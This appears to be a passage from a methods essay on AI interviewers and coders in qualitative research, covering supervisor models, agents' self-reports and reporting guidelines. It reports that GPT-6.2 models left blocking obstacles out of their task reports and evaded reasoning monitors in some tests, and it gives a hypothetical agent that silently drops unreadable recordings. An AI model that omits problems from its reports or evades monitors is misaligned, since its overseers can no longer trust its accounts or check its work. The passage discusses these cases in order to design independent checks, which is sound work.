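A second model can monitor the first during interviews when there are hundreds of conversations, too many for a person to follow. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) describe a system in which GPT-5 or Claude Haiku talks to the participant while Claude Sonnet 4 supervises. The supervisor assesses whether the conversation is meeting the researchers' goals and ethical rules, then advises the interviewer on where to go next. Because it works in the background, it can influence the next question but presumably can't take back one the participant has already heard.

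In their three studies, Liu and Yu never turned the supervisor off or counted the errors it caught. Their results therefore describe the whole system and can't show what the supervisor contributed.

In the first study, 20 people tried the platform, and many said they felt less anxious than in an ordinary interview. The researchers still found some repetitive questions, context drift in longer conversations, and missed cultural nuances, such as academic hierarchy. A supervisor should ideally catch faults like these. It may have prevented many others, but nobody knows whether it did.

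The second study compared 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human ones from a collection of broadcast interviews. A radio presenter has a few minutes and an audience, so this is a poor comparison for a research interview. The measures, which included how varied the vocabulary was and how similar the sentences were in meaning, were also unsuited to finding errors. An interviewer who keeps asking leading questions on the same subject could score well on similarity. Participants' vocabulary was more varied with the AI than with human interviewers, but it was less varied after the researchers statistically matched the interviews on length and topic.

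In the third study, ten academics each talked to either a human interviewer or the AI about using AI in research. Analysts who didn't know who had conducted each interview found that the AI interviews brought out technical detail, and Liu and Yu report more candour about sensitive topics such as academic integrity. The human interviews contained more specific bad experiences and more cultural nuance. There were only ten participants, from fields as different as philosophy and speech recognition, so much of this could be due to who was in which group.

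A supervisor model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the interviewer model. Suppose 5% of the interviewer's questions are leading. A supervisor that catches 80% of them before they reach the participant reduces the rate to 1%. If the two models make similar mistakes because they were trained in similar ways, and the supervisor catches only 20%, the rate is still 4%.

In the labelling experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, a hint that models from different companies share habits. Llama had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Against the labels of unassisted people, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Some of that gap probably comes from inconsistency among the crowdworkers rather than errors by the models, but a team should still be wary of treating a second model's approval as equivalent to a second person's.

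Testing a supervisor would not be difficult. A team could switch it off in a random half of the interviews and have people mark leading and repetitive questions without knowing which interviews were supervised. It could also plant faults in old transcripts and count how many the supervisor finds. Until someone does this, the best-supported use for a second model is choosing which transcripts people should read first. Mistakes in that choice do little harm if people also check a random sample of the others.

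### What agents report about their own work

Agents usually finish a task with a short report on what they did, but these reports can omit problems, which is a reason not to rely on them as a check. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

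The tests did not involve interviews, but missing files are common in fieldwork. Suppose a team gives an agent 40 recordings, three of which won't open. The agent summarises the other 37 and writes that "participants were broadly satisfied with the clinic". If the three damaged files all came from the same remote village, where the phones were older, the agent has left out that village without reporting the omission.

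A few lines of ordinary code can compare the list of recordings with the list of transcripts and report any transcripts that are missing or suspiciously short. The program should count the files and search for every quotation itself, rather than rely on the agent's reports of what it processed or checked.

Reading a model's intermediate reasoning may reveal a problem that the final report omits, but this check may be getting less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. To check how an agent handles a damaged recording, a field team should therefore put one among its real files, where the test is harder to detect.

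Self-reports are still useful when they describe a problem. If an agent reports that it could not understand a recording, someone should listen to it. A report that everything went well gives much less information, because an agent that left out a problem would write the same thing.

### What guidelines require

The established guidelines for interview research mostly require researchers to describe their checks but let them choose which to use. COREQ, a 32-item checklist from 2007 that is common in health research, covers how many people coded the data, whether participants received their transcripts for correction and whether they commented on the findings. It also covers minor themes and diverse cases, which should make it harder to overlook the three objectors in a workshop of 20. Under SRQR, a 21-item standard from 2014, researchers report the techniques they used to make their analysis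 credible, such as participant checks or an audit trail, and why they chose them.

The 2021 version of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's code of ethics requires members to disclose whether people or software coded the answers. If software did, members must name it and give its settings or decision rules. They must also describe their checks on data quality, including any re-contacts with respondents.

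All three documents predate the use of language-model agents as interviewers, and none sets a minimum sample or an acceptable error rate. A study can satisfy COREQ's item on participant checking by stating that there was none.

Newer proposals are closer to what a reader of AI-coded interviews needs. Gao and colleagues cite Oksanen and others, who recommend that researchers report how well the AI's codes match their own and look closely at the codes with the worst results. Looking closely at the worst codes is especially sensible because an average can hide one useless code among 20 good ones, as the Bangladesh study showed. Gao and colleagues also cite work by Nyaaba and others that requires a model to supply the exact sentence and page number behind each code.

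In the 153 papers that Pang and colleagues reviewed, authors frequently raised concerns about validity and reproducibility, yet they overwhelmingly studied closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run. If the company behind such a model changes or withdraws it, nobody can repeat the analysis exactly. Saving the prompts, outputs, model version and dates at least lets others inspect what happened.

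A few sentences in the methods section would tell readers most of what they need to know about the human check. For the invented study of 2,000 interviews, the researchers could write: "Two bilingual coders listened to a random 200 recordings and coded them before seeing the AI's codes. The coders found the theme in 18% of the recordings, and the AI found it in 30%. We report the corrected figure of 18%, with a 95% interval of 13.5% to 22.5%. Nobody checked the other 1,800 interviews."
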